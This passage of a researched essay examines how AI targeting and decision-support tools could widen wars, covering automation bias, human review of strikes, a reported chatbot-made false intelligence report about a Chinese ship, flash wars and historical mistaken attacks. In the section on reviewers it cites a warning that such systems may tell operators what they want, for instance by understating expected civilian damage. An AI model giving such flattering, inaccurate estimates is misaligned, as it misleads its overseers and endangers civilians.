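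In the same case, the KGB and its allies were developing RYaN, an early attempt at software to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. The proposed signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. The American advisory board thought that RYaN had created a vicious circle, in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and many intelligence officers distrusted the whole idea.

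Their distrust may have been useful. KGB offices abroad had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it, so a working system would have received many false signs of war. A modern model could process such reports far better, but it would need a way to tell which ones the senders believed. Rupp's access to NATO headquarters gave East Germany much more direct evidence of NATO's plans than a count of parked cars could.

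### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are a more recent test, and involved real strikes between two nuclear powers. On 22 April, gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. It called its actions "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had not targeted any military facilities. Indian officials later said they had privately given Pakistan's military the same message. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians, and it shot down Indian aircraft.

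India kept to its first limit for about a day. On 8 May it attacked Pakistani air-defence radars and said it was responding in the same domain and with the same intensity as Pakistan. B's leaders misread this kind of attack in the twelve-site scenario. Pakistan did not treat India's attack as the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, though it could not have known from India's first announcement how far India would go.

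Both sides also used drones on a large scale. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 of them towards 36 places on the night of 8 May, possibly to test India's air defences and gather intelligence. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. Testing air defences is a natural first step towards a larger attack, but a state may also test them without planning one. Drones may have helped to contain the fighting, because each government could show its public that it was responding without sending more pilots across the border.

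The most dangerous strikes came on 10 May, when India fired missiles at several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Another was at Sargodha, near hills where outside analysts suspect Pakistan has stored nuclear weapons. India denied hitting the hills. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead.

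Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day, and each side indicated that it would stop if the other did. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls its nuclear weapons. The announcement looked like a nuclear signal, but the defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place. The two armies' heads of operations agreed a ceasefire by telephone that afternoon.

After the strikes of 10 May, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. Nazir and Imtiaz argue in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that such disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict and even led to a nuclear confrontation. They do not show that either government believed the fakes. An Indian officer acknowledged the use of an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy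 of 94 per cent, but there is no public evidence that AI chose the targets near nuclear sites.

India's most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, said that both sides had behaved rationally and that there was a lot of room between conventional operations and the nuclear threshold. The outcome supports him, but he had an interest in presenting India's strikes as safe, just as Sanaullah did in presenting them as reckless. The fighting also lasted only four days, so it is some evidence that two governments can recognise limits in a short conflict, but weaker evidence that they could do so for weeks while losing radars and air bases.

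### How states recognise limits

States often read limited aims correctly, partly because some limits are easy to see. During the Korean War, American commanders generally kept their bombers out of China, and China and the Soviet Union did not attack American bases in Japan. A border or a coastline makes a good limit because both sides can find it on a map and notice when someone crosses it. The choice of weapon can also show that an attack is limited, since a state that uses only short-range drones cannot be using them to destroy missiles deep inland.

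Such limits can still be visible when strikes use AI. If A attacks only coastal sites, B can see that A has spared the interior, however many strikes A makes and however quickly. But geography is less helpful when the sensitive objects are inside the area under attack, as in Rawalpindi, or when long-range drones can take off from lorries near their targets.

A state can use private messages to explain aims that its actions leave unclear. In June 2025 Iran gave advance notice of a missile attack on an American base in Qatar, in retaliation for American strikes on its nuclear sites. The attack killed nobody, and the United States did not retaliate. Iran could give notice without defeating its purpose, which was mainly to be seen to respond. A could not announce its raid on B's radars beforehand without putting its pilots at risk. It could send a message as the missiles landed, but B would have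 little reason to believe it.

Better surveillance might give B evidence that is harder to fake. A major attack usually requires preparations, such as moving tanker aircraft, dispersing bombers and loading ships. Suppose that B's satellites would detect no such preparations in 90 per cent of limited operations and 25 per cent of major attacks. In the earlier example, detecting none would reduce B's estimate of the probability of a major attack from 31 to about 11 per cent, even though its view of A's methods was still out of date. AI could help by searching thousands of images for these preparations.

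This would work only if B's leaders trusted the images and kept receiving them. AI Frontiers describes Chinese war games in which each side uses AI to try to mislead the other about what is happening, and B's leaders would know that A might be doing the same. A might also have destroyed the ground stations that receive the images. If A's planners wanted B to see that no second wave was coming, they would have to leave some of B's surveillance working, even if that made the raid more dangerous for their own pilots.

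## Human approval, and the loss of time to check

Governments that use AI for targeting usually promise that a person will approve each strike, as Admiral Cooper did during the Iran war. How well this protects against escalation depends on what that person can find out in the time available. For some strikes that widen wars, the person would not learn enough from the file however long they studied it.

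### What a reviewer can catch

In the twelve-site scenario, a reviewer in A has the best chance of catching the mistake about C's tracking station. C may list its stations on a public website, and the photograph may show a sign or a flag. But a screen that reads "radar site, 91 per cent" gives the reviewer no reason to look for this evidence.

The danger of striking B's warning radar is harder for a reviewer to notice because the radar is correctly labelled. The reviewer would have to know what else the radar does, or ask someone who knows. British forces give this kind of question to a policy adviser. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while the policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a third party whose support a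 peace settlement will need. No fixed rule settles such questions, so the policy adviser's judgment depends on what they have read and heard. They might know that C has technicians at a radar site, but probably not that B secretly uses the radar for nuclear warning.

The software may also make the adviser's job harder. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a system may recommend escalatory actions because it optimises for tactical results. It may also produce the answers operators want, for instance by understating expected civilian damage when an accurate estimate would hinder the mission. A policy adviser who relied on that estimate would be assessing the strike with inaccurate information.

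In the misread raid, all twelve files are accurate, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time should approve every one. Someone who looked at the whole plan might notice that twelve radars failing in the same minute would resemble the start of a major attack, and might spread the strikes over several nights to reduce that danger. Otherwise, only people in B can catch the error, and an officer there has to judge what the attack means. Stanislav Petrov made a similar judgment in 1983, when he correctly reported a Soviet computer's warning of American missiles as a malfunction.

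### The Chinese ship

During the Iran war, one such check came very late. On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report had circulated through the US military that spring stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship before officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

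Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, summarizes CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had information from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The analyst entered it into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and produced the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated it.

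The formatting may have done as much harm as the original mistake. An officer who received a chatbot's answer might have asked what it was based on, but an official report looks as though its author has already checked. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) similarly says that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look conventional.

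Officials examined the underlying intelligence only after military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, and they called off the operation.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that CNN's report does not establish exactly what led officers to discover the error. If the rules require officers to trace the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though dangerously late. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky. The ship's nationality may have helped, because boarding a Chinese vessel is unusual enough for someone senior to ask for the evidence. A warehouse in Iran, on a day with 1,000 other targets, might not have received the same attention.

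The story rests entirely on unnamed sources, and not all of them confirmed every part. Ynetnews credits the whole account of the preparations to four people. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* says that four sources described the move to intercept, two described the boarding party and two said that aircraft were airborne. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations headquarters did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

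CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew of the mistake. One source told CNN that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no figures.

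One source also said that the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. A case from 1993 suggests that war was not the most likely outcome. The United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious but did not retaliate with force. However, China had agreed to that search. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship during a war could have met resistance, and a few deaths would have left both governments with a much harder decision.

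The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence services could make this mistake without a chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

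Although this was a boarding and not a strike, a false label like the one on the cargo can also produce a wrong target. The case is also better evidence about language models than the Minab strike, where the known fault was an old record. If CNN's sources are right, a model created the false claim about the cargo, and the claim got as far as an operation.

### How readily people accept a machine's advice

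Keating calls the ship case a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. But too little is known about the analyst to be sure whether he or she trusted the chatbot too much or was simply in a hurry.

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, as the analyst apparently did, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Some CENTCOM staff may have made the second error before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to warn them of stale intelligence. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

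It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Crootof attributes the USS Vincennes' 1988 attack on an Iranian airliner to a wrong icon on the combat system's display. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write instead that the system correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training the crew to doubt their equipment would have helped in Crootof's account but made things worse in the other.

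Experiments have found automation bias even when the machine only gives advice. Horowitz cites a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely accurate indicators.

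*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest study with a military theme, a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers described some advisers as more thoroughly tested than others.

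Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among those with the most experience. People's responses to advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

If this pattern holds in armed forces, the riskiest time is soon after a new tool arrives, when many people have used it enough to like it but have seen few of its mistakes. The US military may be in that position now. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, within five months.

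In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and were better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

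This is encouraging, but the study cannot isolate the cause. The cadets had learned about AI and high-stakes decisions at West Point, but they had also chosen a military career, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The result also seems to conflict with comments veteran intelligence officials made to CNN that younger analysts who are used to AI tools may be more inclined to trust them. Both could be true, because the study compared cadets with civilians of about the same age and did not test whether either group was more trusting than older officers.

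Both surveys may also underestimate the problem in a targeting cell. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two. An analyst who opens a file and finds a box already drawn around a "launcher" has no earlier answer of their own. The surveys also did not test time pressure, which Horowitz and Kahn left out of their hypotheses because earlier research had linked it to heavier reliance on machines.

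### Lavender, and what a short review can do

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Israel's Lavender system, which ranks people as possible militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

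The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that reviewers had only seconds to check each target. They think the results probably reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept in an identification. Outsiders would need the system's logs to settle the dispute.

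If the officers' account is accurate, the content of the check was as much of a problem as its 20-second length. Suppose that 10 per cent of the 37,000 names, or 3,700, were wrong. Checking only that each target was male would remove the women but leave every civilian man on the list, even if each check took an hour. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a longer review might not have helped much, because commanders had already decided to accept a certain share of errors.

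GZERO Media (2026) reports that the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of AI at first. He changed his mind, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had chosen them. One account does not show how common this is, but it fits Horowitz and Kahn's finding that a little experience with AI can make people trust it too much.

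Reviewers sometimes have little choice but to accept an AI's suggestion. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines an officer facing a screen full of possible targets while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. An AI highlights a single building, and the officer could reject it, but would then have to find a better target before the aircraft turned back.

Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes an American ambition to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds per decision if one person made them all. A hundred reviewers working in parallel would each have six minutes per decision. Adding reviewers helps less with the misread raid, because someone still has to look at all 1,000 strikes an hour together.

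### What careless review costs

The detector in the earlier example flagged 95 real launchers and 99 harmless objects. Suppose reviewers approve all the launchers and reject some of the false alarms.

| Share of false alarms that reviewers catch | Harmless objects approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% |
| 50% | 50 | 34% |
| 10% | 89 | 48% |
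| None | 99 | 51% |

Even if reviewers caught only half the false alarms, the force could truthfully announce that a person had approved every strike.

Checking each of the 194 files for ten minutes would take one person about 32 hours, or a team of four a little over eight. If a commander wanted the list in an hour, each person on that team would have about 75 seconds per file. That might be enough time to notice that a "launcher" is a bus, but rarely enough to find out who owns a building.

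A second reviewer, like a second sensor, helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch half the false alarms independently, about 25 harmless objects get through and 21 per cent of approved targets are wrong. If the second reviewer reads the first one's note and agrees with it, the share of wrong targets stays at 34 per cent, the same as with one reviewer. The commanders in the ship case were in this position, since their document appeared to have been reviewed already.

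Reviewers can also be too suspicious. If they catch 90 per cent of the false alarms but also reject one real launcher in five, they leave 19 real launchers off the list. A commander who loses people to one of those launchers may well tell the reviewers to be less cautious.

Better software does not necessarily solve the problem, because people may check its results less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new detector finds the same 95 launchers and cuts the false alarms from 99 to about ten, but reviewers who used to catch 95 per cent of the false alarms now catch half. About five harmless objects would be approved with either detector. The new detector would save work without making the approved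 list more accurate.

It might still be worth having, because the reviewers would have about 105 files instead of 194 and could spend almost twice as long on each. But their commanders could instead use the time saved to approve more strikes. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that more sensors, more autonomous systems and more complicated networks will require faster and more complex decisions, and that human performance will deteriorate as a result.

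### Automatic replies and the idea of a flash war

After a strike, people can still prevent escalation if they find out what happened before they respond. In the twelve-site scenario, A might discover that it has hit C's tracking station and admit it, and C might wait for an explanation. Finding out takes time, and even a preliminary inquiry into the Minab strike took days.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, popularised the term "flash war" for a conflict in which automated systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene. For example, country A's drone might detect a radar tracking it and fire. Country B's air-defence battery might automatically shoot down the drone and attack the place it came from, and A's other drones might then attack the battery. Each system would be following reasonable instructions, but neither government would have decided to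 start a battle.

Whether such an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side replies. Suppose the first shots are ten missiles, and each side answers every ten incoming missiles with eight. The exchange dies out after about 50 missiles in all. If each side instead answers every ten with twelve, the tenth reply involves 62 missiles and the twentieth 383. Faster replies don't change these numbers, but they leave less time to stop. The two governments have 20 days before the twentieth reply if each reply takes a day, and ten minutes if each takes 30 seconds.

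The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. In a report published that September, US regulators found that a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

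High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, which caused the fund's program to sell faster. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

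The crash is good evidence that programs can interact in ways none of their owners intended. The seller's program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Military software could make a comparable mistake if it treated the number of weapons in the air as a sign of the enemy's intentions when most of them had been launched in response to its own side's fire.

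The comparison is weaker in other respects. Traders had given their programs authority to buy and sell, whereas most armed forces still require a person to approve an attack on another country's territory. The main exceptions are defences such as Phalanx and Patriot, which mostly shoot at things that are already approaching. Missiles also take minutes or hours to arrive, and launchers run out of them. A battle between drones and air defences over a disputed strait could escalate in seconds, but a nuclear war would still require decisions that nuclear powers have so far left to people.

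Markets also have safeguards that wars lack. During the crash, the exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No authority can impose a pause on two hostile states or undo a missile strike. Bargain hunters also had a reason to buy once prices had fallen far enough, whereas a state that stops firing first may just lose more of its forces.

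Automatic pauses did not always help during the 2010 flash crash. Many trading firms' systems stopped when prices moved too far, leaving so few buyers that some shares briefly sold for a penny. A military system that shuts down when it cannot interpret its data could also make matters worse. If B's air defences shut down this way during an exchange of strikes, its commanders might think A had disabled them.

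The most plausible danger is therefore a short, local exchange that leaves both governments with a much bigger incident than either would have chosen. If A's leaders wake to find that 200 missiles have crossed the strait and 60 sailors are dead, they will have time to think, but they will also face a public demanding revenge for an attack that B may honestly say A started.

### Whether speed takes time away or gives it back

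Horowitz thinks AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. As conventional war speeds up, they may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack, or give lower-ranking commanders advance authority to launch. Speed also encourages people to rely on rapid, intuitive judgment, and they are least likely to question a machine when they think this way.

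AI software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to decide whether the warning is real. Suppose a missile from country A takes 15 minutes to reach country B's capital, and B's staff need nine minutes to detect it, identify it and inform the government, which leaves the leaders six minutes. If AI reduces the staff's nine minutes to three, the leaders have twelve. But if A then deploys a missile that arrives in nine minutes, the leaders have only six minutes again.

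Horowitz also doubts that armed forces will adopt AI recklessly in nuclear systems, because they want their equipment to work, test it strictly and like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. He adds that their war plans already account for rapid conventional defeat. His argument is strong for missile warning but harder to apply to the rest of a military. According to the officials who spoke to CNN, American forces and intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent safety standards, and have no single rule for verifying what the tools produce. The analyst in the ship case needed only a chatbot and a template to produce a report that nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship.

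Horowitz describes three stages that people's trust in a new technology may go through. At first they expect too much of it and are prone to automation bias. After some failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. With more experience, their expectations come to match its performance. He calls the model notional and notes that accidents can return an organisation to an earlier stage.

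Militaries have a long history of under-trusting new technology. Union generals in the American Civil War were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked well. In a more recent survey, soldiers who called for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. The same reluctance could be dangerous in a crisis. If B's warning software had produced several false alarms the previous year, B's leaders might ignore it when it correctly reported that the objects approaching their coast were unarmed drones.

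When software warns of nuclear attack, a little too much doubt may be safer than none, because a false alarm could do so much harm. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap could protect against automation bias. But armed forces may find it hard to keep trust steady because they replace their AI models far more often than their rifles. An officer who has spent a year learning which mistakes one version makes may have to start again when the next one arrives.

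## Why past mistaken attacks seldom led to war

When a mistaken strike gets past every reviewer, the government it hits still has to decide how to respond. Governments in that position have nearly always decided against war, and some historians and political scientists conclude that accidental wars rarely if ever happen. If they are right, much of the worry about AI-enabled strikes is misplaced.

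### The case against accidental war

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argues in CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) that conflict proceeds by action and reaction, with leaders choosing at each step whether and how to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and American leaders held off retaliating. In January 2024 a drone attack by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and that April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither attack started a full-scale war. Israel and the United States both went to war with Iran later, but at times they chose.

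Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, rely on the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined the origins of nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and struggled to find an accidental one. They argue that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not its cause. If a collision near Taiwan led to war, in their view, it would be because Beijing had already decided that the time was right. They also think that a government that fears accidental war may cut back its patrols, which gives a rival a reason to stage more dangerous encounters.

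Some scholars also doubt Schelling's model, in which each side's fear of a surprise attack feeds the other's. Trachtenberg, in *History Teaches*, questions whether such fear was ever a major problem in international politics. The model's historical support came from one interpretation of July 1914, which he thinks the evidence contradicts. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, cites modern research that traces the First World War to deliberate choices, and objects that theories of deterrence and bargaining still assume wars can start by accident.

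Fear of being hit first seems to have caused few wars. *Striking First* (Betts, 2003) reports that the political scientist Dan Reiter counted three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. Betts argues that leaders hold back because they can rarely tell whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or precautionary, and because starting a war brings certain harm to avoid an attack that might never come.

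B's leaders faced the same ambiguity when A destroyed their twelve radars, and in that example it pushed them towards striking first. Reiter's count suggests that real leaders more often wait. AI could weaken this restraint if warning software reported ambiguous signs as, say, a 93 per cent chance that an attack was under way. A president might trust that figure enough to start a war, even if a general's hunch would never have been enough.

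In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) widens the earlier argument, holding that crises almost never become inadvertent wars because states protect their freedom to back out of wars they do not want. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, adds that states rarely let computers start wars.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an accidental war. If it is a war that nobody decided to fight, there are hardly any, because armies seldom invade without orders. Jervis more broadly defined a war as inadvertent if the states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values. China's intervention in Korea may meet that definition. Mao decided to fight, but Betts thinks the American attack China feared would almost certainly never have come. Trachtenberg also quotes a historian's judgment that Hitler's diplomatic moves in 1939 set off a world war he had hoped to avoid.

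The sceptics have a strong case that a stray missile will not start a war between two countries at peace, but they have shown much less about whether it could escalate a war that has already begun. Most AI-enabled strikes take place in such wars. Blainey himself wrote that no wars are accidental, but that their length and bloodiness are often unintended. RAND notes that the pressure to escalate can become intense once fighting has made defeat more damaging. German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, when Britain and Germany were already at war, and this helped to bring on the Blitz.

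### Six mistaken attacks

Six mistaken attacks since 1983 help show why governments hold back. None involved modern AI, and none led to war between the attacker and the victim.

| Attack | Killed | When the attacker's government admitted it | Whether the victims' side accepted that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | 269 | After five days | No |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Same day | No |
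| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | Next day | No |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | 176 | After three days | Only in part |
| Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022 | 0 | After two days | Only in part |
| Missile in Przewodów, Poland, 2022 | 2 | Never | Yes, on its own evidence |

The Korean airliner was flying from Alaska to Seoul when it drifted hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory, probably because the crew had left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading. Soviet air-defence officers mistook it for an American reconnaissance plane, one of which had been in the area earlier that night. The Soviet government first implied that the airliner had flown on, then admitted shooting it down but insisted that it had been spying. It recovered the flight recorders and kept them secret for years. President Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity, but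 he imposed sanctions mainly on the Soviet airline and sent his arms negotiators back to Geneva. South Korea demanded an apology and compensation, but the Soviet Union provided neither.

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook Iran Air 655 for an attacking fighter. The Pentagon first said the plane had been descending outside its air corridor, but the Navy's inquiry found it had been climbing inside the corridor. Reagan quickly expressed regret, but Iran called the attack deliberate and took its case to the UN Security Council and later to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Iran did not retaliate openly. Two weeks after the attack it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq, partly because some of its leaders thought the United States was about to join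 the war against them.

The bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were meant for a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. The CIA had used an unreliable method to locate the arms agency from a street map, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. President Clinton apologised, but China's president, Jiang Zemin, would not take his call for several days. Crowds stoned the US embassy, and China suspended military contacts. In June an American envoy went to Beijing with a detailed account of the mistake, which China rejected. The United States later paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and China paid nearly $2.9 million for damage to American diplomatic property.

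Iran shot down the Ukrainian airliner near Tehran a few hours after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq, while its air defences were waiting for a counterattack. According to Iranian investigators, a missile crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the departing airliner seemed to be approaching from another direction. The crew could not reach their command centre and fired anyway. Iran blamed a technical fault until Western governments said publicly that they had intelligence of a missile. Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and Britain, which had all lost citizens or residents, chose legal action, eventually at the International Court of Justice. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim.

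In March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. India said nothing until Pakistan had announced the incident, then blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that people had not followed procedure, and the air force dismissed three officers. Pakistan found the explanation inadequate and asked for a joint investigation, but did not get one. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong.

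That November, during a heavy Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports, citing an American official, said it was Russian, which would have meant that Russia had killed people in a NATO country. Within hours President Biden said the trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, although President Zelensky insisted it was Russian. Poland raised the readiness of some units and consulted its allies, but did not even invoke the NATO treaty's clause on formal consultations.

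### What held the victims back

Because all six cases ended without war, they cannot prove which condition prevented it, but they can show that some conditions were not essential. In three of them, the victims' side flatly rejected the claim of an accident and still did not go to war.

The most consistent feature of these cases is that the victims had good reasons for restraint. South Korea could not fight the Soviet Union, and the United States had no wish to. Iran was exhausted in 1988. China was far weaker than NATO and was negotiating its entry into the World Trade Organization. Canada and Ukraine had neither the means nor the motive to attack Iran. Pakistan had suffered no deaths, and Poland found that the missile had probably come from a country it was helping to defend. AI changes none of these interests. If a strike on an AI-selected target hits a neutral state's embassy, that state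 has about as much reason to stay out of the war as China had in 1999.

A state already under attack has fewer reasons to hold back, because it is already suffering many of the harms that deter a country at peace. Of the six cases, Iran Air 655 is the closest to this situation, because American and Iranian forces were fighting at the time. Iran's exhaustion may have been a major reason for its restraint. In 2026, Iran had lost its supreme leader and was under daily bombardment, so holding back after one more mistaken strike could not keep it out of a war.

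Having time to respond helped prevent war because waiting put the victims in little further danger. China faced no follow-up attack, whether it took a day or a month to answer the bombing of its embassy. The Indian missile was in the air for only a few minutes, and Pakistan could study the wreckage after it crashed. Targeting software does not by itself shorten the time a government has to respond, but AI reduces that time when more strikes are already on the way, or when air defences and drones respond before ministers learn of the attack.

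Another condition, and probably the one AI weakens most, is that each mistake happened only once. A government can believe, or at least pretend to believe, that one attack was an accident, but this is harder after the third. Suppose C's leaders begin with a 5 per cent suspicion that A is deliberately attacking C's property. They expect a deliberate campaign to hit something of theirs in 80 per cent of weeks, and accidents to do so in 10 per cent. A hit is therefore eight times as likely in a week of a deliberate campaign. Their suspicion rises to about 30 per cent after one week with a hit, and to about 77 per cent after two such weeks.

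The second hit is no further evidence that A meant to attack C if one fault caused both hits, such as an old database that lists C's buildings as warehouses. But C's leaders do not know about the database, and A may not have found the fault yet.

A reputation for precision makes mistakes look deliberate. In the example, if C knew that A's strikes were careless enough to hit its property by accident in 40 per cent of weeks, two hits would raise its suspicion only to about 17 per cent. Many Chinese people could not believe that the world's most advanced air force had bombed an embassy because of an old address. Armed forces that advertise how accurately AI picks their targets will find it harder to explain a mistaken strike, especially if they keep the real error rate secret.

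Channels of communication existed in all six cases, but governments did not always use them. Jiang refused Clinton's call, and India did not promptly warn Pakistan even though the two armies have a hotline. Pottinger and Turpin point out that China has repeatedly suspended military talks with Washington and resumed them in return for concessions. They conclude that missing telephone numbers do not cause wars. That is fair for a government that wants a war, but information can matter a great deal to one that is unsure what has just happened. In Poland, allied tracking data helped establish within a day whose missile it was.

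Governments could still telephone each other after an AI-enabled strike unless it destroyed the lines. AI might also provide evidence sooner by matching radar tracks, satellite images and weapon fragments faster than analysts could. If Poland's leaders had received a result in two hours instead of 20, they would have spent less of the night wondering whether Russia had attacked them.

Domestic politics can undo these advantages. The Diplomat's *North Korea and the Fallacy of Accidental Wars* (2013) lists conditions that make accidental war more likely, including poor communication, leaders who put their domestic supporters ahead of foreign policy, and officers who act without permission. Blainey found that officers rarely started wars on their own once the telegraph let governments control them from a distance. He noted one modern exception, the Japanese army's seizure of Mukden in 1931.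 Autonomous weapons bring back some of the earlier difficulty of controlling distant forces, since nobody can recall a drone once jamming has cut its link.

### Whether "the machine did it" would be believed

After an AI-enabled strike on the wrong target, the attacker might say that the strike was unintended and blame the software. India's first statement about its missile gave a similar explanation, and Pakistan asked why such a missile could be launched by accident at all. The inquiry later blamed the people handling the missile rather than the machine.

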